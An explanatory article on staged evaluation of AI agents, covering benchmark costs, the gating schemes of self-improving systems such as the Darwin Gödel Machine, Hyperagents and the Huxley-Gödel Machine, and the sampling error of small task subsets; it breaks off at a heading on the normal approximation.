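# Staged evaluation of AI agents, and what small task subsets can show

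## What staged evaluation is and why agent benchmarks are costly

Staged evaluation tests every AI agent on a small number of tasks first, and only the agents that do well enough attempt more. Developers use it because each run of an agent through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of grading them, can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. The method saves money but provides less information, since an agent's score on ten tasks only roughly predicts its score on five hundred.

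### One attempt at one task

To test a language model on an exam question, an evaluator calls the model once and checks its answer. Fixing a software fault takes many more calls. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a public record of OpenHands, a coding agent, fixing a real fault in which a function returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. By step 20 the agent had written a script that reproduced the fault. At step 23 it fixed the fault by changing one line of the source code, but it kept testing until step 45. Each step needed at least one call to the model.

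Later calls cost more than early ones. A model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it sends the entire history of the attempt with each call. The total number of tokens read (the word fragments by which providers charge) therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds *a* tokens to the history, the *k*-th call reads *ka* tokens and an attempt of *T* steps reads *aT*(*T* + 1)/2. At 1,000 tokens a step, 45 steps leave a history of 45,000 tokens, but the model has read just over a million. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which slows the growth in cost.

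An agent benchmark also needs a place for the agent to work. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how that research group runs the best-known benchmark of this type, 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, Epoch starts a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and installs the versions of other software that the project needs. It blocks the network and deletes the project's later history so the agent cannot look up how a human fixed the problem. The agent gets tools for running commands and editing files. When it has finished, Epoch runs unit tests (small programs that check how the code behaves) to determine whether it solved the issue.

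From here on, "scaffold" means the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of actions. An agent, or system, is a model together with its scaffold, as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, so the same model in two scaffolds counts as two agents. A task is one problem in a benchmark, usually marked solved or not solved. A run is one attempt at a task, or at each task in a set.

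Runs differ, because a model's output varies even when its input does not. It therefore makes sense to give each task *j* a probability *p<sub>j</sub>* that the agent solves it in a single attempt. The average of these probabilities over *m* tasks is the agent's pass@1:

pass@1 = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>m</sub>*) / *m*

An agent with a 90% chance of passing one task and a 50% chance of passing another has an average pass@1 of 70%. Running each task once can only give a score of 0%, 50% or 100%.

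### What a benchmark costs

An evaluation costs roughly the number of agents times the number of tasks each agent attempts, times the number of runs per task, times the average cost of a run. Even a well-funded project has to limit some of these.

The clearest public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University that runs many agents through shared benchmarks and records what each one costs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. Because of the cost, they ran most evaluations only once, so they could not calculate a margin of error from repeated runs. They also did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on the web benchmark Online Mind2Web, because they expected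 it to cost about $20,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000, and reports that by April 2026 HAL had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks HAL's records down by run and by task. In this table, a run is one agent's single pass through all the tasks HAL uses from a benchmark, and costs are fees paid to model providers.

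| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run | Median cost per task | Range per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50-task version) | Software issues | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 | $0.08–32.00 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 | $0.05–11.33 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 | $0.05–17.14 |
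| Online Mind2Web | Web navigation | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 | $0.02–5.37 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 | $1.03 | $0.00–9.62 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 | $0.01–3.61 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 | $0.00–0.90 |

The medians add up to $790 for one agent on all seven benchmarks, but the cost of running a benchmark depends heavily on the agent. On the software issues, the cheapest agent, built on DeepSeek R1, cost 8 cents a task, and the most expensive, built on Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort, cost 400 times as much. The scaffold accounts for some of this variation. Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run one agent on Online Mind2Web and $1,577 to run another, though the two agents' accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

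Those are mostly prices from 2025. Newer figures do not suggest that similar tasks have become more expensive. Running each of three frontier models once on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026, or less than $2 a task, according to figures that Shi and colleagues took from a public leaderboard. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, lists $166 to about $800 for 300 tasks.

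Tasks have become longer. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, the mean cost per task ranges from $3.90 to $89.90 depending on the model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. The average task took 262 model calls and cost $48, and the whole benchmark cost from $285 with the cheapest model to $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest. At $48 per task, running all 15 models once would cost about $56,000, more than HAL spent on nine benchmarks. These figures are estimates from list prices with no discount for repeated text, so an actual bill could be much lower.

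Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra's runs cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task. Unsolved tasks are presumably harder, which explains part of the gap. But an agent that has not succeeded also tends to continue until its time runs out, and each further call includes a longer history, which adds to the cost.

Besides provider fees, agent benchmarks require time and computing hardware. *Video2World* (2026), which tests coding agents that build simulations from video, estimates that running nine agents on 222 problems required about $9,700 in fees, 1,044 hours of agent time, and 286 hours on graphics processors for grading. HAL spread its attempts over hundreds of virtual machines because some benchmarks would otherwise have taken weeks.

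Evaluating agents for a published leaderboard incurs these costs once per agent. A developer pays them again after each change to a prompt, tool or model, and Shi and colleagues expect dozens of benchmark runs in a single development cycle. The number grows further when software develops the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own agent code and has to test each new version.

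### Two ways to run fewer tasks

An evaluator could cut costs by limiting the time or money an agent may use on each attempt, but this changes what the evaluation measures. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results in March 2026 suggesting that modest limits on computing understate what models can do in cybersecurity tasks. In the three-hour runs of Li and colleagues, 42% of all successes came after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have moved the model Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. A less drastic option is to stop an attempt once its result has become predictable. Shi and colleagues do this with a classifier trained on other agents' attempts, which removes 13–26% of the steps, a useful saving that still leaves most of the cost.

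Evaluators usually run each task only once already, which leaves the number of tasks to reduce. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, divides the methods for doing this by whether the evaluator fixes the tasks in advance or uses early results to decide what to do next.

With a fixed subset, every agent attempts the same smaller set of tasks. The evaluator can choose these tasks at random or use past results. Ndzomga, for example, keeps the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44–70% of a typical benchmark. Because the set is fixed, the evaluator can run all the attempts at the same time and compare any two agents task by task. A fixed subset can also be enough for a young project. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, and adds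 that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets.

Staged evaluation tests agents in stages, each with more tasks than the last. To reach the next stage, an agent must pass a gate, which is usually a minimum score, so some agents are tested more than others. The idea is older than agent benchmarks. Flash-HELM, a procedure for ranking language models, runs a small evaluation on all the models and larger ones only on the leading candidates.

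Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an agent and a benchmark of 50 tasks, at the median HAL price of $3.26 a task. Testing every version on every task takes 5,000 attempts and costs $16,300. If every version instead attempts 10 tasks, and only the 20 with the best scores attempt the other 40, the total falls to 1,800 attempts, or $5,868. The same money would pay for testing every version on a fixed subset of 18 tasks. The developer can therefore choose between 18 results for every version, or 50 results for each of 20 versions and only 10 for each of the other 80.

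The staged plan suits a developer who wants to find a good version and does not need to rank the poor ones. Its weak point is the gate, where the developer drops versions based on the least evidence in the whole procedure. A good version that happens to do badly on its first 10 tasks is eliminated unless the developer retests it. Staging also increases the elapsed time, because the second stage cannot begin until the results from the first are in.

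### What a small evaluation is supposed to find out

Whether 10 or 50 tasks are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Evaluators often use a single percentage to answer four different questions, and the evidence on small subsets differs for each. For example, an agent might solve 30 of 50 tasks taken from a benchmark of 500.

If an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks in one run, its pass@1 on those tasks is still uncertain, because it might solve 27 or 33 in a second run. Repeating the tasks narrows this uncertainty, but adding new ones does not.

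An evaluator who runs an agent on 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks can only estimate its score on the full benchmark, because the agent never attempted the other 450 and a different draw of 50 could have given a different score. The difference between the score on the sample and the score on all 500 is called sampling error. A short formula gives its typical size, and it disappears if the agent attempts every task. In practice, evaluators do not always run the full set. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477.

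The full benchmark is itself a sample when the goal is to estimate how well an agent would do on similar tasks in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely. In the results that accompany *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST worked with question-and-answer benchmarks, but the same reasoning applies to agents. It assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the wider population, which is often doubtful for agent benchmarks.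 Ndzomga describes agent benchmark tasks as a convenience sample, and running more of them does not make the sample representative.

Ranking several agents can be easier than estimating their scores, because errors that the agents share cancel out. If the 50 tasks are easier than the rest and raise every agent's score by ten points, every score is wrong but the order is still right. Ndzomga finds that small subsets preserve rankings better than they predict scores. The errors don't cancel out when the tasks favour one agent over another, and cancelling helps little when two agents are nearly equal.

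A ranking should also state whether it ranks models or whole systems, where a system is a particular model in a particular scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, find that current benchmarks rank systems much more reliably than models. A company choosing a coding agent to buy can use the ranking of systems. Someone comparing the underlying models has to test them in several scaffolds, because with only a few scaffolds in the data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would improve the ranking of models only slightly.

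## Case reports: staged evaluation in self-improving agent systems

A program that develops an agent may produce dozens or hundreds of versions, most of them no better than earlier ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, evaluates its versions in explicit stages (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can find such proofs for a realistic agent, so the DGM tests each change on coding tasks instead.

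### How the DGM tests its agents

The search starts from one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the DGM picks an existing agent as a parent. OpenAI's model o1 reads logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and proposes one improvement, and the parent writes it into a copy of its own code. The underlying language model stays the same, so only the scaffold changes.

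On SWE-bench Verified, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks. This stage only checks that the agent can still edit code, because a bad change can break it. Working agents attempt 50 more. An agent attempts another 140 only if it solves at least 25 of these 60 tasks (more than 40%) and ranks in the top two of the archive, which holds all working agents so far. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, an agent must solve more than 40% of its first 10 tasks to attempt the next 50.

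Zhang and colleagues describe the 40% threshold as a heuristic based on the noise in preliminary runs, and give no calculation for it. The threshold is demanding on Polyglot, where the best agent they found solved 38% of the 50 tasks. An agent at that level would solve about four tasks in ten, but it needs five to pass. Unless the first 10 tasks are easier than the rest, good agents will often fail.

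An agent that fails still has some chance of becoming a parent, as long as it can edit code. The DGM picks parents at random, with probabilities proportional to this weight:

*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the agent's score and *n* is the number of working agents already made from it. When *n* is 0, an agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5 and one that scores 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the weaker agent is about a tenth as likely to become a parent.

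Keeping weak agents seems to have helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents. When Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that the highest-scoring agent always became the parent, the search reached 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% under the original rule. However, they report repeated searches only for Polyglot, so chance may account for some of that difference.

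### What the stages cost and saved

One search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Running 60 tasks cost $350, or about $5.83 each, so testing 80 agents on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000.

Of the 80 agents, 41 (51.3%) could still edit code. If all 80 attempted 10 tasks and these 41 attempted 50 more, the DGM made 2,850 attempts in the early stages, which cost about $16,600. That leaves roughly $5,400 for writing the new agents and for the 140-task stage. That stage costs about $817 per agent, so only a handful of agents can have reached it. These figures are rough because some agents cost more per task than others.

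Stopping the 39 broken agents after 10 tasks instead of all 200 saved up to $43,000. This part of the saving carries little risk, since an agent that cannot edit code cannot solve the tasks. The 40% rule is riskier because it separates working agents by their scores.

The DGM's SWE-bench tasks also cover only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. All of the first 10 tasks come from Django, a web framework, as do 153 of the full 200, and the rest come from Sphinx and Astropy. Reassuringly, the coding agent OpenHands scored about the same on these 200 tasks (51.0%) as on the whole benchmark (53.0%). But the DGM's best agent, unlike OpenHands, was selected for its results on these particular tasks, and Zhang and colleagues do not report its score on all 500.

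### Subset scores and full-benchmark scores

On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues did run the starting agent and the best agent on the full benchmark. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison. It describes a successor to the DGM that can rewrite the procedure that proposes changes as well as the agent that solves tasks. The researchers kept the DGM's Polyglot tasks and its 40% gate, and ran the search five times. The table gives their medians for the best agents.

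| System | Agent | 50-task subset | Full benchmark | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Starting agent | 14.0% | 14.2% | −0.2 |
| DGM | Best agent | 38.0% | 30.7% | +7.3 |
| Hyperagents | Starting agent | 14.0% | 8.4% | +5.6 |
| Hyperagents | Best agent | 34.0% | 26.7% | +7.3 |

The DGM's gain was 24.0 points on the subset and 16.5 on the full benchmark, so about a third of the apparent improvement disappeared. A difference of 7.3 points is fewer than four tasks in 50, which could be luck. A drop is also to be expected because the search chose this agent for its success on these 50 tasks, and the best of many scores tends to be a lucky one (the winner's curse). Another reason to expect a drop is that o1 proposed its improvements after reading logs from the tasks used for testing.

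The full Polyglot benchmark has 225 tasks, including these 50, and the overlap makes the drop look smaller. If the agents had the same results on the 50 both times, the best agent solved about 28.6% of the other 175 and the starting agent 14.3%, a gain of 14.3 points.

Most of this improvement seems to be real. The best agent from the SWE-bench search, which the DGM had never tested on Polyglot, solved 28.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark, almost as much as the agent selected on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent's gain depended heavily on the model it ran on. The search had used o3-mini. When the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, its score on the full benchmark rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three tasks in each case.

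In *Hyperagents*, the gain held up better, at 20.0 points on the subset and 18.3 on the full benchmark. The subset still overstated the scores of both the starting agent and the best one. The two systems start from different agents, and the same 50 tasks overstated the starting score in *Hyperagents* by 5.6 points but gave an almost exact score for the other starting agent, so no fixed correction would have fitted both.

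Another team, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), found a smaller gain when they ran Hyperagents as a baseline in *Predict Before You Modify*. The median improvement was 5.42 points, from a starting score of 16.27%, on 166 Polyglot tasks not used in the search. Their searches ran for 40 iterations instead of 80, which may explain much of the difference.

*Hyperagents* also includes an example in which a small set of tasks overestimated two scores but gave nearly the right difference between them. On 100 test tasks in grading olympiad mathematics, an agent from the search scored 70.0% and an existing grader, ProofAutoGrader, scored 67.0%. On the full benchmark they scored 60.1% and 56.1%, so both scores fell by about ten points while the agent's lead changed only from three points to four.

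### Gates for different kinds of task

Hyperagents uses a different gate for each kind of work.

| Kind of task | First stage | Needed to continue | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot coding | 10 tasks | At least 5 solved | 50 tasks |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 10 papers | At least 1 correct | 90 papers |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 3 attempts at one task | At least 1 score above zero | 3 more attempts |
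| Grading olympiad mathematics | 10 solutions | At least 1 correct | 90 solutions |

Outside coding, these gates do little more than catch broken agents. An agent that accepted or rejected papers by coin toss would get at least one of 10 right 99.9% of the time. The check is still useful, because the starting agent scored zero on papers by failing to give its answers in the required format.

When an agent fails a gate, Zhang and colleagues count every task it has not attempted as a failure. On Polyglot, an agent that solves four of its first 10 tasks therefore scores 4 out of 60, or 6.7%, although it solved 40% of what it attempted. One more success among those 10 could have let it be scored on all 60. The lower score makes the agent much less likely to become a parent. Hyperagents weights parents much as the DGM does, but replaces the 0.5 in the formula with the average score of the three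 best agents. If that average is 34%, an agent scoring 6.7% gets about a tenth of the weight it would get at 40%.

The rule is even stricter when the same search covers both paper review and robotics. An agent that fails either gate gets no further tasks of either kind, so a version that improved at reviewing papers but broke its robot code would not get the additional review tasks needed to measure the improvement.

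### Choosing the next test after every result

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) runs one task at a time, without fixed stages, and uses all the results so far to choose which agent attempts the next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, object that the DGM keeps testing its newest agent even after nine failures in a row, while an older agent with some successes waits.

The HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent gets the next task. For an agent that has solved *s* tasks and failed *f*, it forms a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*) distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. It then draws one random number from each agent's distribution and gives the task to the agent with the highest number.

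Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, B has solved 1 of 2, and C has failed all 9. A's draws average 58% and B's average 50%. B's curve is much wider because it rests on only two results, so B often draws the highest number and is tested again. C draws a number above 50% about once in a thousand draws. As the budget runs out, the HGM narrows all the curves, which concentrates the remaining tests on the agents with the best records.

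Under a separate rule, the HGM creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tasks each. If every agent attempted 60 tasks, the same budget would cover 13 agents.

To choose a parent, the HGM pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants. If an agent solves 4 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 6 and 8 of 10, its pooled score is 18 of 30. The aim is to find agents that lead to good successors, even if their own scores are ordinary. In the SWE-bench experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how well the pooled score predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.78, against 0.29 for the agent's own score, which the DGM uses. They gave more weight to agents with more results, and without that weighting the gap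 narrowed to 0.51 against 0.41. The pooled score also draws on later tests of the descendants, although Wang and colleagues excluded the branch that contained the best descendant.

They then gave both systems 800 tests. The HGM's best agent scored 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's scored 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%, again a difference of two tasks. These results are weak evidence that the HGM finds better agents, because the differences are small and both systems had selected their agents on the same tasks. The HGM also used much less computing time, with 517 processor-hours against the DGM's 1,231 on SWE-bench, and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot. Part of that saving comes from running tests in parallel, which is easier when a system does not have to finish one stage before starting the next.

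A larger HGM search ran 8,000 tests across the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, enough to test only 16 agents on every task. The best agent solved 61.4%, up 8.2 points from 53.2%. On tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that are not in SWE-bench Verified and so were not used in the search, the score rose 5.3 points, from 34.8% to 40.1%.

Wang and colleagues also noticed that the first results to come in are too favourable, because agents usually finish easy tasks sooner. Many agents succeeded on their first 10 completed tasks and then did much worse. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 results. This problem could affect any system that acts on results as they arrive. A gate can avoid it by waiting for 10 specified tasks instead of using the first 10 to finish, which would let weak agents through.

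### Comparing a new version with its parent

GEPA, a method for improving an AI system's prompts, compares each new prompt's score with its parent's rather than with a fixed threshold. It runs a parent prompt on a small batch of training tasks (a minibatch), then has a language model revise the prompt after reading what happened. *AdaGEPA* (2026) states that the new prompt goes on to the full validation set only if its average score on the same minibatch is higher than its parent's.

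This is a paired comparison, since both prompts attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard minibatch lowers both scores, so the gate adjusts for task difficulty, unlike a fixed 40% threshold. When tasks are marked only as solved or not solved, the new prompt has to solve at least one more than its parent to pass. If the parent solved every task in the minibatch, no revision can pass.

The new prompt has one advantage on the minibatch, because the model wrote it after seeing those tasks. GEPA therefore keeps minibatch results separate from validation results. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which compares several methods for improving agents, notes that GEPA's check uses training tasks and comes before any test on the validation set.

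The number of task runs saved depends on the sizes of the two sets. If the minibatch has 5 tasks and the validation set has 100, a rejected revision takes 10 task runs (5 for the revision and 5 for its parent), and an accepted one takes 110. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) contrasts this approach with SkillOpt, a related method that tests every revision on its selection set and keeps only those that beat the best score so far.

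According to the original paper, *GEPA* (2025), the method chooses parents from the prompts that lead on at least one task, and favours those that lead on many. This keeps prompts that are strong on a few tasks but would be discarded in a ranking by average score. GEPA then selects the final prompt by its average score on the validation set. Because the search uses that set many times, the winning score can be too high. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) proposes testing several revisions at once, partly so that the search adapts to the validation results less often.

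AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 to search for better algorithms, tests programs in stages that DeepMind calls an evaluation cascade. A small initial test removes faulty programs. The user can supply several sets of test cases, each harder than the last, and a new program moves to the next set only if it has done well enough on all the earlier ones. This suits problems where a program that fails easy cases has little chance on hard ones. That assumption is less safe for agents, since an agent may fail an easy task because of a formatting error and still be good at difficult ones.

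Newer systems look for evidence that takes less compute than running even a few tasks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent provides an additional signal before the full Polyglot evaluation. Xie and colleagues use a language model to predict how a proposed change will affect each task. If the predicted score is below the parent's, the system revises the change once and then tests it regardless of the new prediction. A wrong prediction can therefore cause an unnecessary revision, but it cannot eliminate an agent before that agent has attempted a task.

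### The agents that failed the gates

These projects show that developers can run staged searches for thousands of dollars, and that the selected agents usually also improve on tasks outside the search. They do not show how many good agents failed the gates. An agent that fails the DGM's Polyglot gate has results on only 10 tasks, so the published scores cannot show whether it would have beaten the eventual winner.

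The consequences of such a mistake differ between systems. A rejected agent in the DGM can still become a parent, so its useful changes may survive in its descendants. The HGM may return to a neglected agent later. GEPA adds a prompt to its pool only if it passes the minibatch check, so a good revision that fails is lost unless the model writes something similar again.

Someone could measure the loss by running the rejected agents on the full benchmark. The DGM's public code repository, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, links to the model output logs from the experiments, and Zhang and colleagues promised to release the code changes behind every agent in the archive. At their figure of $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks, running 80 agents on all 225 tasks would cost about $1,500, less than a tenth as much as one SWE-bench search.

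## Theory: the sampling error of a small task set

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper sets a 40% gate without calculating how far chance can move a score on 10 tasks. This short calculation needs only the number of tasks and the agent's solve rate, if the evaluator draws the tasks at random.

### The standard error of a solve rate

Suppose an agent would solve a share *p* of all tasks of some kind. An evaluator draws *n* of these tasks at random, runs each once, and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of one result is its average squared distance from *p*. The result is 1 with probability *p*, at a squared distance of (1 − *p*)², and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, at a squared distance of *p*². The average is therefore

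*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of solved tasks has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). The score is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². Taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the score and *p*:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With many tasks, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The table gives this 95% margin in percentage points.

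| Tasks | Standard error at *p* = 50% | Margin at *p* = 50% | Margin at *p* = 20% or 80% | Margin at *p* = 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | ±31.0 | ±24.8 | ±18.6 |
| 50 | 7.1 | ±13.9 | ±11.1 | ±8.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | ±5.5 | ±4.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 | ±2.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. Going from 50 tasks to 200 cuts the margin from 14 points to 7 and, at HAL's median price for software issues, costs another $489 per agent.

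Evaluators don't know *p*, so they use the observed score instead. An agent that solves 30 of 50 tasks has a score of 60% and an estimated standard error of 6.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 74%. The 95% means that if evaluators kept drawing 50 new tasks and calculating an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain *p*.

Because *p* is a fixed number, this particular interval either contains it or misses it, so 95% is not the probability that *p* lies between 46% and 74%. A second score on 50 new tasks has its own error, so it falls inside the first interval only about 83% of the time, not 95%.

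The interval also covers only random variation from drawing and running the tasks. Faulty tests, or tasks unlike the work the agent will do, can make the score wrong by any amount without widening the interval.

### Differences between tasks and chance within a task

Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and another always solves half of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both have a solve rate of 50%, and the formula gives both the same standard error when they attempt each task once. Repeated runs on the same tasks would make the measurement of the first agent more precise but add no information about the second.

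To separate the two cases, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the agent's probability of solving task *i*. The between-task variance *B* is the variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* across tasks. The within-task variance *W* is the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), the part due to chance in each run. If the agent attempts *n* tasks *K* times each, the variance of its score is

Var = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

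With one run per task, this reduces to the earlier formula. *B* is the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*² minus *p*², and *W* is *p* minus the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*², so their sum is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Running every task twice reduces the total variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because they don't change *B*/*n*.

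A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between repeats and new tasks. If the budget pays for *R* = *nK* runs, the variance is *B*/*n* + *W*/*R*. The within-task term is the same however the developer divides the runs, while the between-task term shrinks with every added task. One run on each of as many tasks as possible is therefore the best division until the tasks run out. This is how 200 runs perform in Miller's example:

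| Tasks × runs per task | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 3.5 points | ±6.9 |
| 100 × 2 | 4.1 points | ±8.0 |
| 50 × 4 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 |
| 20 × 10 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 |
| 10 × 20 | 9.6 points | ±18.8 |

An evaluator who ran 10 tasks 20 times each and treated the results as 200 independent tasks would report a margin of error of 7 points instead of 19. Miller warns against this pooling and recommends averaging each task's runs first, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

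Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, to remove within-task variance. If a model answers true-or-false questions with evenly spread probabilities, zero temperature turns every probability into 0 or 1. This eliminates *W* but triples *B* from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance of a single run stays the same and repeats can no longer reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance was between tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and within tasks at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

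### Subsets of a fixed benchmark

The formulas so far apply to tasks drawn from an unlimited supply. Estimating only the score on one benchmark of *N* tasks is slightly easier, because each task the agent attempts leaves fewer tasks with unknown results.

The size of this advantage follows from one fact. If the evaluator drew all *N* tasks, the errors from the draw would cancel exactly. For that to happen, any two draws must have a covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) of −*B*/(*N* − 1). The between-task variance of an average over *n* draws is then

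*B*/*n* − ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *B*/(*N* − 1) = (*B*/*n*) × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)

The last fraction is the finite-population correction. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shrinking benchmarks, uses the same correction for random subsets, which makes the error zero when the subset contains every item.

The correction applies only to the between-task variance:

Var = (*B*/*n*) × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) + *W*/(*nK*)

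Running the whole benchmark therefore removes the between-task variance but not the variance from chance in each run. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses a more detailed formula, whose corrections likewise reduce the terms for the choice of sources and tasks but not the term for chance in each attempt.

Some studies have an even narrower target, the total of one recorded result per task on a leaderboard, and check how well a subset predicts it. Since nobody runs the agent again, its successes and failures are fixed, and the correction shrinks the whole variance. The table compares the three targets for a benchmark of 500 tasks with Miller's evenly spread probabilities and one run per task.

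| Tasks run | Margin for all similar tasks | Margin for pass@1 on the 500 tasks | Margin for one recorded result on the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31.0 | ±30.9 | ±30.7 |
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±13.6 | ±13.2 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±6.5 | ±5.4 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.6 | 0 |

The correction hardly matters for 10 or 50 tasks. An estimate from 50 tasks out of 500 is almost as imprecise as one from 50 out of a million, even though the 50 tasks are a tenth of the benchmark. At 200 tasks the choice of target starts to matter, and a study of recorded results will make subsets look somewhat more accurate than they are for a developer who runs an agent afresh.

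Wang argues that most evaluators should use the widest target, because they care about the underlying ability, not the particular questions. He allows exceptions, such as a driving test with published questions, where only the within-task variance counts.

Once the agent has attempted every task in a fixed benchmark, only repeated runs can improve the estimate further, and the number of repeats can vary by task. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts from a classical result that the best number of runs for a task is proportional to √(*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)), where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's chance of success on task *i*. A task with a 50% chance of success should therefore get many repeats, and a task the agent always solves should get none. The evaluator does not know these probabilities in advance, so the method runs every task a few times and uses the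 results to allocate the remaining runs.

How much the variance can be reduced depends on the benchmark. If the tasks' success probabilities were evenly spread, knowing them perfectly would reduce the variance by only about 7%. If half the tasks had certain outcomes and the other half were coin tosses, the same knowledge would halve it.

Repeating a few tasks also helps an evaluator estimate how precise the score is. With one run per task, an evaluator cannot tell whether an agent would always get the same result on a task or whether its results vary by chance. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. They ran every task once and 220 random tasks a second time, then used the number of disagreements between the two runs to bound the error in the score. With the same budget of 1,100 outputs, their intervals were narrower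 on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The intervals were for the average of the 4,400 planned runs, so the gain does not carry over to the wider population of tasks.

### The dispute over the normal approximation

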